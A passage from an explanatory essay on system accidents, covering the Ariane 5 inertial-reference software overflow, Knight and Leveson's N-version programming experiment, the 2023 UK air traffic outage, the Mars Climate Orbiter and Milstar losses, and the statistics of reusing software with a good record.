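Programmers can protect a conversion with extra instructions that check the value first or deal with the error afterwards. These use processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the SRI's computer. Project staff told the Inquiry Board that this limit was why some conversions had no protection.

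The engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might cause this type of error. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They wanted to leave some variables unprotected to meet the workload target, but that doesn't explain why they chose BH.

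The choice depended on how large BH could become, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to work this out. Nobody had fully understood what values BH might take if alignment continued after lift-off. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. Garlington points out that the SRI's developer therefore lacked the data it needed to check the assumption. The prime contractor's staff had the trajectory, but they had taken part in the decision to omit it, so he doubts they would have questioned the omission in a review.

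Partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect. The source code contained no explanation of why three variables were left unprotected, and the project had so much other documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it there. The Board thought that this had effectively hidden the assumption behind the decision from reviewers, though not deliberately.

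Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, later gave a slightly different account. In Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) he recalled that the developer had originally included a guard against such values and had removed it to reduce the load on the processor. The Board's report mentions no such removal, only that engineers added protection for four variables and not for the other three. The official version is probably more reliable, since the Board wrote it within weeks of examining the code. Both accounts give processor load as the motive. (Engineers have also disagreed about whether to call the loss a software error at all, and RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure* lists several rival diagnoses, which the next section discusses.)

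### Why no test exposed it

The supplier tested the SRI rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it with the Ariane 5 countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory in the SRI's requirements. Engineers could have run this test on the ground by mounting the unit on a turntable to imitate the launcher's rotation and feeding it artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the planned flight. The Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the problem.

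Engineers had another opportunity at the project's Functional Simulation Facility, where they ran many complete simulated flights. These were closed-loop simulations, in which the main computer's steering commands change the motion of the simulated launcher, which in turn changes the sensor readings the computer receives. The engineers simulated the normal trajectory, trajectories with various disturbances, and equipment failures. They used many of the real components but replaced the two SRIs with software models. They used the real SRI only in simpler tests of its electrical connections and communication with the main computer.

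The original plan had been to include the real SRIs and feed them simulated gyroscope and accelerometer signals. In 1992 the project changed this decision, for four reasons:

- The SRIs should count as fully qualified by their own equipment tests.
- The facility could not generate signals precise enough for the navigation software in the main computer, which depended on very precise SRI measurements.
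- Engineers could simulate the failure of an SRI with a model but not with real equipment.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and might reduce the precision further.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the conclusion. A system test should also check that the whole system works in its particular application, and the Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the SRI's own qualification or its previous use on Ariane 4 had validated it. A less accurate simulation that included the real units would have been better. Engineers could have demonstrated the guidance system's precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

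This answers the concerns about precision. The point about failures seems to justify using a model in some of the simulations, but not in all. The claim that the SRIs were fully qualified was the weakest of the four reasons, because the equipment tests had not included the Ariane 5 trajectory. In the Board's view, engineers may reasonably replace a component with a simulator, but only after checking carefully that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out. Neither the equipment tests nor the simulations had tested the real SRIs on the Ariane 5 trajectory. The Board was a little more cautious about the simulations than about the missing equipment test, and wrote only that simulations with the real SRI "could" have detected the failure.

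### Why the back-up unit gave no protection

A back-up SRI is useful when a fault affects only one unit, as most random hardware faults do. According to the Inquiry Board, the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware faults. If all faults are of this kind, it makes sense to shut down an SRI after any exception, because the exception probably means that something in the unit has broken and an identical, working unit can take over. The shutdown was also final, because a restarted SRI could not easily recalculate the launcher's attitude in flight.

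No component in either SRI had broken on Flight 501. Both units ran the same program and measured the same motion, so both attempted the same impossible conversion and shut down. The Board thought the SRIs could have kept sending their best estimates of the attitude instead.

The earlier calculation for two 99% reliable parts assumed that their failures were independent. Suppose that a random hardware fault stops any one unit with probability *h*, and that the flight produces a situation the software cannot handle with probability *s*. Such a situation stops every copy of the program, so the probability of losing both units is

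P(both stop) = s + (1 − s) × h²

If *h* and *s* are both 1%, a single unit stops on 1.99% of flights. Adding an identical back-up reduces this to about 1.01%, and adding a third unit reduces it to about 1.0001%. More copies can remove almost all of the hardware risk, but the software risk stays at 1%. On the Ariane 5 trajectory *s* was close to 100%, so even ten identical SRIs would have stopped within moments of one another.

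### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

An obvious remedy is to run different software on each unit. In N-version programming, which researchers first proposed in 1978, N teams work separately to write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and the system adopts the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 will both fail on only one in a million.

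Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. All worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. It evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 results for each input.

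Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. They counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and even the least reliable was correct on 99% of the inputs.

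Under independence, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that none fails, found by multiplying together the 27 programs' individual chances of success, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. By the author's calculation from the published failure counts, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The difference amounted to about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

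Some combinations of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. That Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so less than one joint failure would be expected if the two programs failed independently. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71, so a majority vote among those three would have had no correct program to choose on those inputs. Many other pairs never failed together.

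The averages give a fairer idea of what separate development achieved. The author calculated the figures below from the same failure counts, assuming that the system can always tell which program is right if only one fails.

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Two identical copies of a program | 702 |
| Two of the separately written programs | 13 |
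| Two programs that fail independently (theory) | 0.4 |

Using two separately written programs reduced failures by a factor of about 54, a large improvement over two identical copies. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the pair's reliability.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle-numbered point is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer considered only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct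 in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, which came from a single problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the one with the most experience of real-time programming also wrote a program containing several shared faults. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue more generally,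 in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems require.

The practical objection to N-version programming was that N programs cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with the technique again because language models now write programs cheaply. A later section discusses whether AI models also tend to make the same mistakes.

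It is uncertain whether separately written software would have saved Ariane 5. A second team might have protected BH or stored it in a larger format. But both teams would have received the same requirements, which kept alignment running after lift-off, omitted Ariane 5's trajectory and specified a shutdown after any exception. Knight and Leveson's experiment provides little evidence about such errors, because Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already been tested and believed that none of the shared faults came from it.

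Engineers have an easier task when a system can stop safely, which a launcher in flight cannot do. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, without having to determine which program was right.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

An air traffic control system in the UK stopped in much the same way as Ariane 5's SRIs, 27 years later. NATS, which controls civil flights over the country, uses a program called FPRSA-R to pick out the part of each flight plan's route that lies in UK airspace and prepare it for controllers. The primary and back-up systems were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

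At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the primary system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan described the route as a series of waypoints, which are places identified by short codes. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, had added extra waypoints to it, as it routinely does. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK's aviation regulator had appointed, describes what the software then did:

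1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point and rejected two candidates, because neither appeared in the airline's original plan.
3. It tried the next candidate, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.
4. It found DVL in the original plan and accepted it. There, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.

In the resulting route, the aircraft left UK airspace long before entering it. The software raised a critical exception, and the primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The back-up took over, received the same plan and went through the same steps, including disconnecting itself. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

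Restarting the systems did not help, because the message switch that supplied the flight plans kept each one in its queue until it received confirmation that processing was complete. Whenever engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, the switch sent the same plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again. More than four hours passed before they contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers worked out that the plan had to be moved out of the queue. The panel noted that both the switch and FPRSA-R were behaving as designed.

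In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 800 the system typically processed in a busy hour. NATS restricted the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people. The panel estimated that the total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. NATS could keep flights safe by letting fewer aircraft take off, so shutting down after an unexpected error was much more defensible for its system than for a launcher's guidance system.

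NATS defended the rule, saying the software could not tell whether the problem affected one flight plan or many. The panel still thought the system should have been able to set such a plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept a plan that had already stopped the primary system from reaching the back-up. Both companies said the back-up was mainly for handling hardware faults and broken connections to other systems. Ariane 5's second SRI was based on a similar assumption.

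NATS wrote in its own investigation that the primary system "had not failed, but had acted as programmed". This is true, but the program was not what NATS had asked for. Its design guide described logic that would have handled the duplicate waypoint, and the supplier missed this when writing the code. The shutdown was therefore probably a component failure, though some doubt remains because NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement. So the case is better evidence about identical back-ups than about accidents without component failure.

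NATS identified six features that a flight plan had to combine to cause the shutdown. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without one, but not all of those plans went through the same software. In an addendum to the CAA review, the panel reported that the original 2018 version lacked the same logic but had a separate check that NATS did not know about. This check would have identified the route as nonsensical and sent the plan for manual processing while the system continued with the others. The supplier largely rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version did not include the check.

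If the back-up had still been running the 2018 software, it would probably have kept running when the flight plan stopped the primary. But somebody would have had to adapt the old version to the new airspace and maintain both versions. NATS does use different software in the main and back-up versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but it said the main obstacle to doing so more widely was the cost of development, integration and safety checks. The Ariane engineers lost a launcher after keeping a function they no longer needed. Their reluctance to change working software looks more reasonable, though, given that the supplier of FPRSA-R removed a safeguard its customer did not know about when it rewrote a program.

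## Did every part meet its specification?

Whether a component failed on Ariane 5 or Mars Polar Lander depends on the standard used. The usual standard is the component's own written specification, but an investigator could also use the specification of the whole system, or what the designers intended, whether or not they wrote it down. The anti-theft device on the ferry met its own specification, but not any sensible specification for a ferry service, which would require that cars can drive off at the other end. It also didn't do what its designers intended, which was to stop thieves without stopping customers.

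The table applies these standards to Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander and two other losses from 1999 in which a part did depart from what someone had specified.

| Part | Its own specification | The system's specification | The designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5's SRI software | Met | Unclear | Not met |
| Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software | Largely met | Not met | Not met |
| Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster-data program | Not met | Not met | Not met |
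| The Milstar launcher's roll filter, with its constant | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier of the SRI "was only following the specification given to it". That specification required a shutdown after any exception and did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The launcher needed attitude data for its whole flight, but the Board quotes no launcher-level requirement for this in its public report, and it attributes the shutdown rule to "the system specification". The designers intended the rule to replace a broken unit with a working one, but it switched off two units that the Board called "still healthy".

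Mars Polar Lander's programmers worked from a document that lacked the sentence forbidding use of the touchdown data at high altitude. They followed the rest, though one could argue that the two contact readings needed to stop the engines should have been current, since readings a minute old do not show that a leg is on the ground. The missing sentence would have settled this. The software did not meet the system-level requirement, because it used readings from well above 40 metres. Leveson writes that it operated "exactly as specified", which is true at most of the programmers' document.

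### Mars Climate Orbiter and Milstar

Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Its solar panel was on one side, so sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft, and the wheels sped up to compensate. Every so often small thrusters fired to let the wheels slow down, and each firing changed the spacecraft's course slightly. A program on the ground calculated the effect of these firings for the navigators.

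According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface documentation required this program to supply its results in newton-seconds, but the program supplied them in pound-seconds. A pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators would have read a firing of 10 newton-seconds as about 2.25. The firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the errors added up over nine months. The last course correction aimed for a first closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. A calculation after the loss, using the right units, gave 57 kilometres, which was below the lowest survivable altitude of 80 kilometres.

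Oberg's report that nobody had specified the units therefore looks wrong. NASA (2009), a later safety message, adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the interface specification.

The Milstar launch of 30 April 1999 failed because of a misplaced decimal point. The launcher's upper stage, a Centaur, had a filter to stop it from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. An engineer entered a constant in the flight software file as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Leveson recounts that the filter then output a roll rate of about zero whatever the stage was doing. The flight control software relied on that figure and gave commands that made the stage unstable. The stage used up its control fuel and left the satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite and launcher together cost more than $1.2 billion.

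Both were component failures by the usual standard, but Leveson groups them with Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander because all of these losses showed some aspects of system accidents. No equipment stopped working in either case. The navigation software and the Centaur's flight control software processed their data correctly, and the harm came from wrong data that another program had supplied. The satellite's manufacturer had worked out that the Milstar filter was unnecessary, but the programme kept it for "consistency", much as the Ariane programme kept alignment for commonality.

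In both cases people noticed symptoms of the error. The orbiter's navigators compared several ways of calculating its path, and one consistently put it closer to Mars than the others. They never resolved the difference. A week before the Milstar launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral saw roll rates much lower than they expected. One of them left a voice message for the specialists in Denver, who attributed the low values to an expected change in the filter settings. On launch day another engineer ran a check that found nothing wrong, but the program used default constants instead of those loaded for the flight.

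In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, similarly blamed the orbiter's loss on the systems engineering and checks that should have caught the error, not on the error itself. That is a good reason to study these cases alongside the others to learn how organizations miss mistakes, but they are poor evidence that a system can be lost when every part meets its specification.

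### The dispute over Ariane 5

The Inquiry Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" of the SRI. It apparently meant that the specification itself was wrong, since it accepted that the supplier had done as instructed. It also wrote that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system", because software is a highly detailed design. It criticized the project for assuming that software was correct until shown to be faulty, and thought engineers should assume it was faulty until shown to be correct. The reviews also contributed, because the reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limits or realised that the tests could not expose them.

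Engineers read this short report in very different ways. Nuseibeh collected interpretations for a magazine column, starting with the programmers' view that the disaster was clearly a programming error.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, disagreed. They also ruled out bad management, the programming language, the design, the implementation and, for the most part, the testing. In their view, analysis had shown that the overflow could not happen on Ariane 4, and a programmer need not check for something proved impossible. They called the loss a "reuse specification error" because the project had reused a routine that worked only for inputs below a certain size, and nothing in the code stated that limit. They give the earlier analysis too much credit, since the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in it, but their point about the unstated limit does not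 depend on how good that analysis was.

### What a contract would have expressed

Bertrand Meyer had created a programming language, Eiffel, in which programmers can write such limits into the code. He called the approach Design by Contract. A precondition is a statement of what must be true before one part of a program may call another, and a postcondition is what the called part then guarantees. For the conversion that stopped the SRIs, a precondition in a notation like Eiffel's could look like this:

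```
convert (bias: REAL): INTEGER
    require
        bias >= -32768
        bias <= 32767
```

The version that Jézéquel and Meyer printed had its own faults. Garlington, who had worked on the flight control software of several US fighter aircraft, pointed out that it took an integer as input, although the Ariane software stopped while converting a floating-point number into an integer. The processor would have raised its exception before reaching the precondition. The printed version also had an upper limit but no lower one. It was only a sketch in a two-page magazine article, but two specialists wrote it with the accident report in front of them. An engineer on the project, who had no reason to suspect this variable, could easily have made a similar mistake.

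Even a correct precondition contains only the limit. To find out whether it holds, somebody has to work out how large BH will become. With the invented growth rates used earlier, the answer depends on what that person believes about the flight:

| Assumption | Largest BH | Does the precondition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment stops at lift-off | 0 | Yes |
| Alignment runs for 40 seconds on Ariane 4's trajectory | 8,800 | Yes |
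| Alignment runs for 40 seconds on Ariane 5's trajectory | 44,000 | No |

Only someone who knew both that alignment continued after lift-off and how fast Ariane 5 would gain horizontal velocity could have found the violation.

Jézéquel and Meyer thought that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. One of the three ways they suggested was for the program to check its preconditions during the flight, though they conceded that the limit on processor load would probably have ruled this out. The check would not have helped much anyway, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the specified response to any exception was to shut the SRI down.

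The program could also check the contract's conditions during testing. But nobody tested the real SRI on Ariane 5's trajectory, so in the tests that were run, BH would have stayed within its limits and the check would have passed. A test on that trajectory with the real SRI would have stopped the SRI and revealed the problem, with or without a contract. Garlington makes both points and concludes that an integrated system test was the more promising remedy.

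Jézéquel and Meyer put most weight on their third suggestion, that reviewers would have read the preconditions and compared each one with the code that called it. Garlington replies that this would have required a whole series of things to go right:

- The programmers would have had to write down a limit that they thought BH would never reach, and write it correctly.
- The review team would have needed experts on the whole launcher, which the SRI's supplier may not have had.
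- Those experts would have had to read the source code, when in his experience senior system designers preferred documents in English.
- They would have had to examine this precondition closely, among a great many others.
- They would have needed the trajectory.

Garlington concludes only that Jézéquel and Meyer had not shown that contracts were likely to expose the fault. He gives no probabilities, but if each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

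Garlington seems right that contracts would not have been a complete remedy, but the Board's findings support Jézéquel and Meyer more than he allows. The Board noted that the SRI's specification did not state how the unit's implementation restricted its use. It thought that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that one would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board was close to asking for a precondition, though one written in a document and not necessarily in the code. A written limit might also have prompted somebody to ask for the trajectory.

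Both men later softened their claim. Meyer said it would be silly to present contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw, since in hindsight many methods could have. Jézéquel, in a message that Irvine (1997) quoted in a newsgroup, called the accident a reuse problem and, to a lesser extent, a system integration testing problem. This is closer to Garlington's position than the original article was.

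### A system engineering error?

In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, rejected the idea that the software was at fault. He argued that programmers can decide the range of a variable that matters only inside a program, but not of one that depends on the outside world, as BH depended on the launcher's velocity. Physics determines that range, and the engineers responsible for the whole system have to supply it. They had not done so, and he thought it unfair to blame the programmers for failing to guess it.

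Le Lann supported this with a thought experiment in which the engineers had built the conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result. The launcher would have been lost in the same way, and the Board would presumably have reported a hardware design error instead of a software one. He considered both labels meaningless. He added that the flight would still have been lost even if the engineers had proved every module correct against its specification.

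Le Lann wrote that the main computer received BH and used it to steer the nozzles, but the Board described BH only as an indicator of alignment precision. If the Board is right, Le Lann's mistake undermines his suggestion that checks in the main computer could have made up for the missing check on BH, but it does not affect the thought experiment.

Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduced the ten faults of his first analysis to a single cause, which was that nobody had specified that alignment must stop at lift-off. He argued that only an engineer who knew Ariane 5's technology could have known it had to stop then, and that it made no difference whether the function was old or new, or hardware or software. The next two launchers flew with alignment switched off after lift-off, so correcting the alignment code could not have contributed to their flights.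 The title refers to an imaginary launcher, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that would have needed the function in flight.

In RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, Peter Ladkin, who led a Bielefeld University research group that studied computer-related accidents, reviewed the dispute. He partly agreed with Jézéquel and Meyer. If a language forced programmers to state what should happen after every possible error, somebody would have had to write an explicit instruction to do nothing about an oversized BH, and an inspector could have noticed it. But he argued that other measures would have worked too, so Jézéquel and Meyer still had to show that theirs was more reliable. He found Le Lann's argument "compelling".

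In 2005 O'Halloran, the former Board member, published a paper that complicated both the reuse diagnosis and Le Lann's. According to Ladkin's summary in *Ariane notes* (2005), an earlier SRI had used mechanical gyroscopes and a program written in assembler, a low-level language. When engineers switched to laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the quick alignment function in Ada. The calculation that later overflowed had probably made sense only for mechanical gyroscopes, so the new SRI may not have needed it even on Ariane 4. O'Halloran therefore described the problem as "a more subtle 're-use' of the old requirements" rather than straightforward reuse of software.

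Ladkin's conclusion that no software was reused seems too strong. The assembler program was no longer in use, but the Board described the SRI software on Ariane 5 as practically the same as that on Ariane 4. Engineers seem to have carried an old requirement into a new program and then used that program on both launchers. Jézéquel and Meyer's reference to ten-year-old software is probably inaccurate too, since the Board described the requirement, not the code, as roughly ten years old.

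O'Halloran also doubted that anyone could have known early in the Ariane 5 programme that quick alignment would be useless. Later design decisions may have made it so. This weakens Le Lann's claim that its uselessness was obvious to Ariane 5's engineers, at least for the period when they wrote the SRI's requirements. They could still have revisited the requirements after those decisions.

Meyer and Le Lann each recommended a method he had helped develop, and neither could test whether it would have saved the launcher. Le Lann's diagnosis is more convincing, because the missing information concerned the launcher's flight, and the SRI's programmers could not have found it by studying their own specification more carefully. A stated limit would still have helped a system engineer see that the information mattered.

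### Writing the specification narrowly enough

A sceptic could say that the phrase "no component failed" means little, because any accident can be described that way if the specifications are narrow enough. If the interface document for Mars Climate Orbiter had not mentioned units, the same program would have produced the same numbers and the spacecraft would still have been lost, but no component would have failed. If the SRI's specification had required it to work on every Ariane 5 flight, both SRIs would count as having failed. The label depends on how the specification was written, and a supplier has an interest in promising as little as possible.

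The sceptic is right that the label does not describe a physical difference between accidents, but it is useful because it indicates which checks could have found the problem. Comparing the orbiter's program with its interface document would have exposed the wrong units. On Mars Polar Lander, comparing the program with the programmers' document would not have exposed the danger, because that document lacked the crucial sentence. Comparing the document with the system requirements would have shown that the sentence was missing. On Ariane 5, the SRI's requirements omitted the trajectory, so somebody had to compare the software with the planned flight. After a loss like either of the last two, checking more carefully that each part meets its specification would not find the same kind of problem.

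This defence works only if investigators judge each component against its specification as it stood before the accident. They also have to say what the specification left out, because a component will rarely fail to meet a specification that requires very little.

Whether a component failed can also depend on where investigators decide it ends. Leveson writes of the filter software and the flight control software in the Milstar launch that "Neither failed", because both operated correctly on the instructions and data they had. That is true if the filter is only the program. But the launcher flew with a program and a constant, and the constant was not the one its designer had specified. It is more natural to treat the two as a single component, which failed.

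The tests were just as narrow in scope. The contractor responsible for independent checks tested the filter program with default values and separately confirmed that the designer's constant was correct. Both passed, but nobody tested the program with the number the engineer had actually typed in.

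## Why a good record in one use does not establish safety in another

Suppose that a rental company has fitted an anti-theft device to the cars at its inland branches for five years without a complaint, and now wants to use it on the coast. A manager might argue as follows:

1. The device has worked at the inland branches.
2. The device has not changed.
3. The coastal branch resembles the inland branches in every respect that matters to the device.
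4. So the device will work at the coastal branch.

The manager can check the first premise against the complaints file and the second against the part number. The third, the similarity premise, is harder to check because the manager has to know what matters to the device, and the inland record does not show that. If no inland customer ever took a car on a boat, five years of good results contain no information about how the device behaves on one.

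People who argue from a good record often leave out the premise that the new use is similar to the old one. "It has worked for years and we haven't touched it" sounds complete without that premise, and the engineers who kept Ariane 4's inertial software for Ariane 5 seem to have reasoned in much the same way.

For many mechanical parts, an engineer can compare two uses by a single measure of stress. A beam that has held ten tonnes for years will normally hold five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software usually has no such measure. Software fails on particular combinations of events, and they knew of no way to compare how demanding two environments are and so predict a program's reliability in one from its record in the other.

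In *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, Leveson and Weiss (2004) describe a space contractor, United Space Alliance, that tried to use aircraft GPS receivers in spacecraft. The company expected the proven units to need little adaptation or testing. But the receivers had software problems that never appeared on aircraft flights, which last minutes or hours, and that could appear on much longer space flights. The documentation the company received did not include the designers' assumptions about use on Earth. Testing the software and resolving its problems took far more time and money than the company had planned.

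Reused software may also have been changed for its new use. According to its developers, Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster software came from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, where it converted English units to metric. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so the team put in a new equation. They did not notice that the old one included the conversion factor, which nobody had documented.

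### What 100 clean flights show

Statistics can put a number on a good record. Suppose that a program fails on each flight with probability *p*, independently of the other flights. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

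The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Drug researchers use this "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

For 100 flights without a failure, the exact formula gives 2.95%, or about 3%. If the program failed on 3% of flights, a clean run of 100 would happen only about one time in 20. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 3% of flights. This is a weaker assurance than many people would expect from a perfect record, because a failure rate just under that limit would still average almost three losses in the next 100 flights.

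It also applies only if future flights have the same operating profile. The reason is clear from a formula for the probability of failure that Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes from traditional software engineering:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that situation *x* occurs in a given use, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over all situations. F depends only on the program and its requirements, while P depends on the use. Moving an unchanged program to a new launcher can therefore change P(x) for every situation even if F stays the same.

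A program might have a single fault that makes it fail whenever the launcher gains horizontal velocity faster than a certain rate. Its chance of a clean record on the old launcher would then depend on how often that launcher exceeds the rate.

| How often the trigger occurs on the old launcher | Chance of 100 clean flights |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| On 1 flight in 1,000 | 90% |
| On 1 flight in 100 | 37% |
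| On 3 flights in 100 | 5% |

A perfect record is good evidence against the last row, but it barely distinguishes between the first two. If the new launcher accelerates harder, so that the trigger occurs on every flight, the program will fail every time, whichever row was true of the old launcher. The 3% bound is still correct for the old launcher but does not apply to the new one.

### When a rare situation becomes common

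A new use more often changes how frequently familiar situations occur. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how this affects the bound for systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Each event that requires a shutdown is a demand, and different kinds of event form different classes of demand.

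In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes in the proportions that engineers expect in operation. The bound on its failure probability is 0.1% per demand, which matches the rule of 3. Only six of the tests belong to the rarest class, which is expected to account for 0.2% of demands. If that class instead accounts for 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 4%.

This is because six clean tests prove very little. By the same formula, they rule out only a failure probability above 39% for that class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. If the engineers had run another 300 tests of the rare class in advance, the bound would have risen only to about 0.22%. If they had never tested a class at all, they could not rule out that the system always fails there. The bound is therefore 100% for a trigger that occurs on every flight of a new launcher and never occurred on the old one.

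An engineer who has good reasons to think that the new use is no harder than the old one can still treat the record as some evidence of safety. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence the record provides for a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. They suppose that 14% of driving scenarios are adverse in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so their assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the new season. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season.

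The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most one in 1,000 spring or summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in those seasons, the method supports at least 84.4% confidence that it does. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, those 1,000 scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 in spring or summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, and confidence approaches a limit that depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, including the belief that summer is no worse than winter. No amount of winter driving can replace that belief. An assessor relying on a summer record to approve winter driving would have much less reason to believe that the new season is no worse.

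### What testing can establish when the use stays the same

Even the first premise, that the software worked in its old use, often supports less than people think. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability, they calculated the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

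After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the program can claim better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. If the program needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can be tested for only 1,000, the observer must essentially believe that it meets the requirement before the test begins.

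For critical systems on civil aircraft, regulators expected fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with such a system would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. But someone with no prior opinion of a system's reliability would need to see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds that it would run for another billion without one.

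Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a program that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Testers running one copy continuously would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Engineers can establish more modest levels of reliability. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. Completing 5,000 tests without a failure is enough for 99% confidence in that claim, provided that the simulated demands match the real ones.

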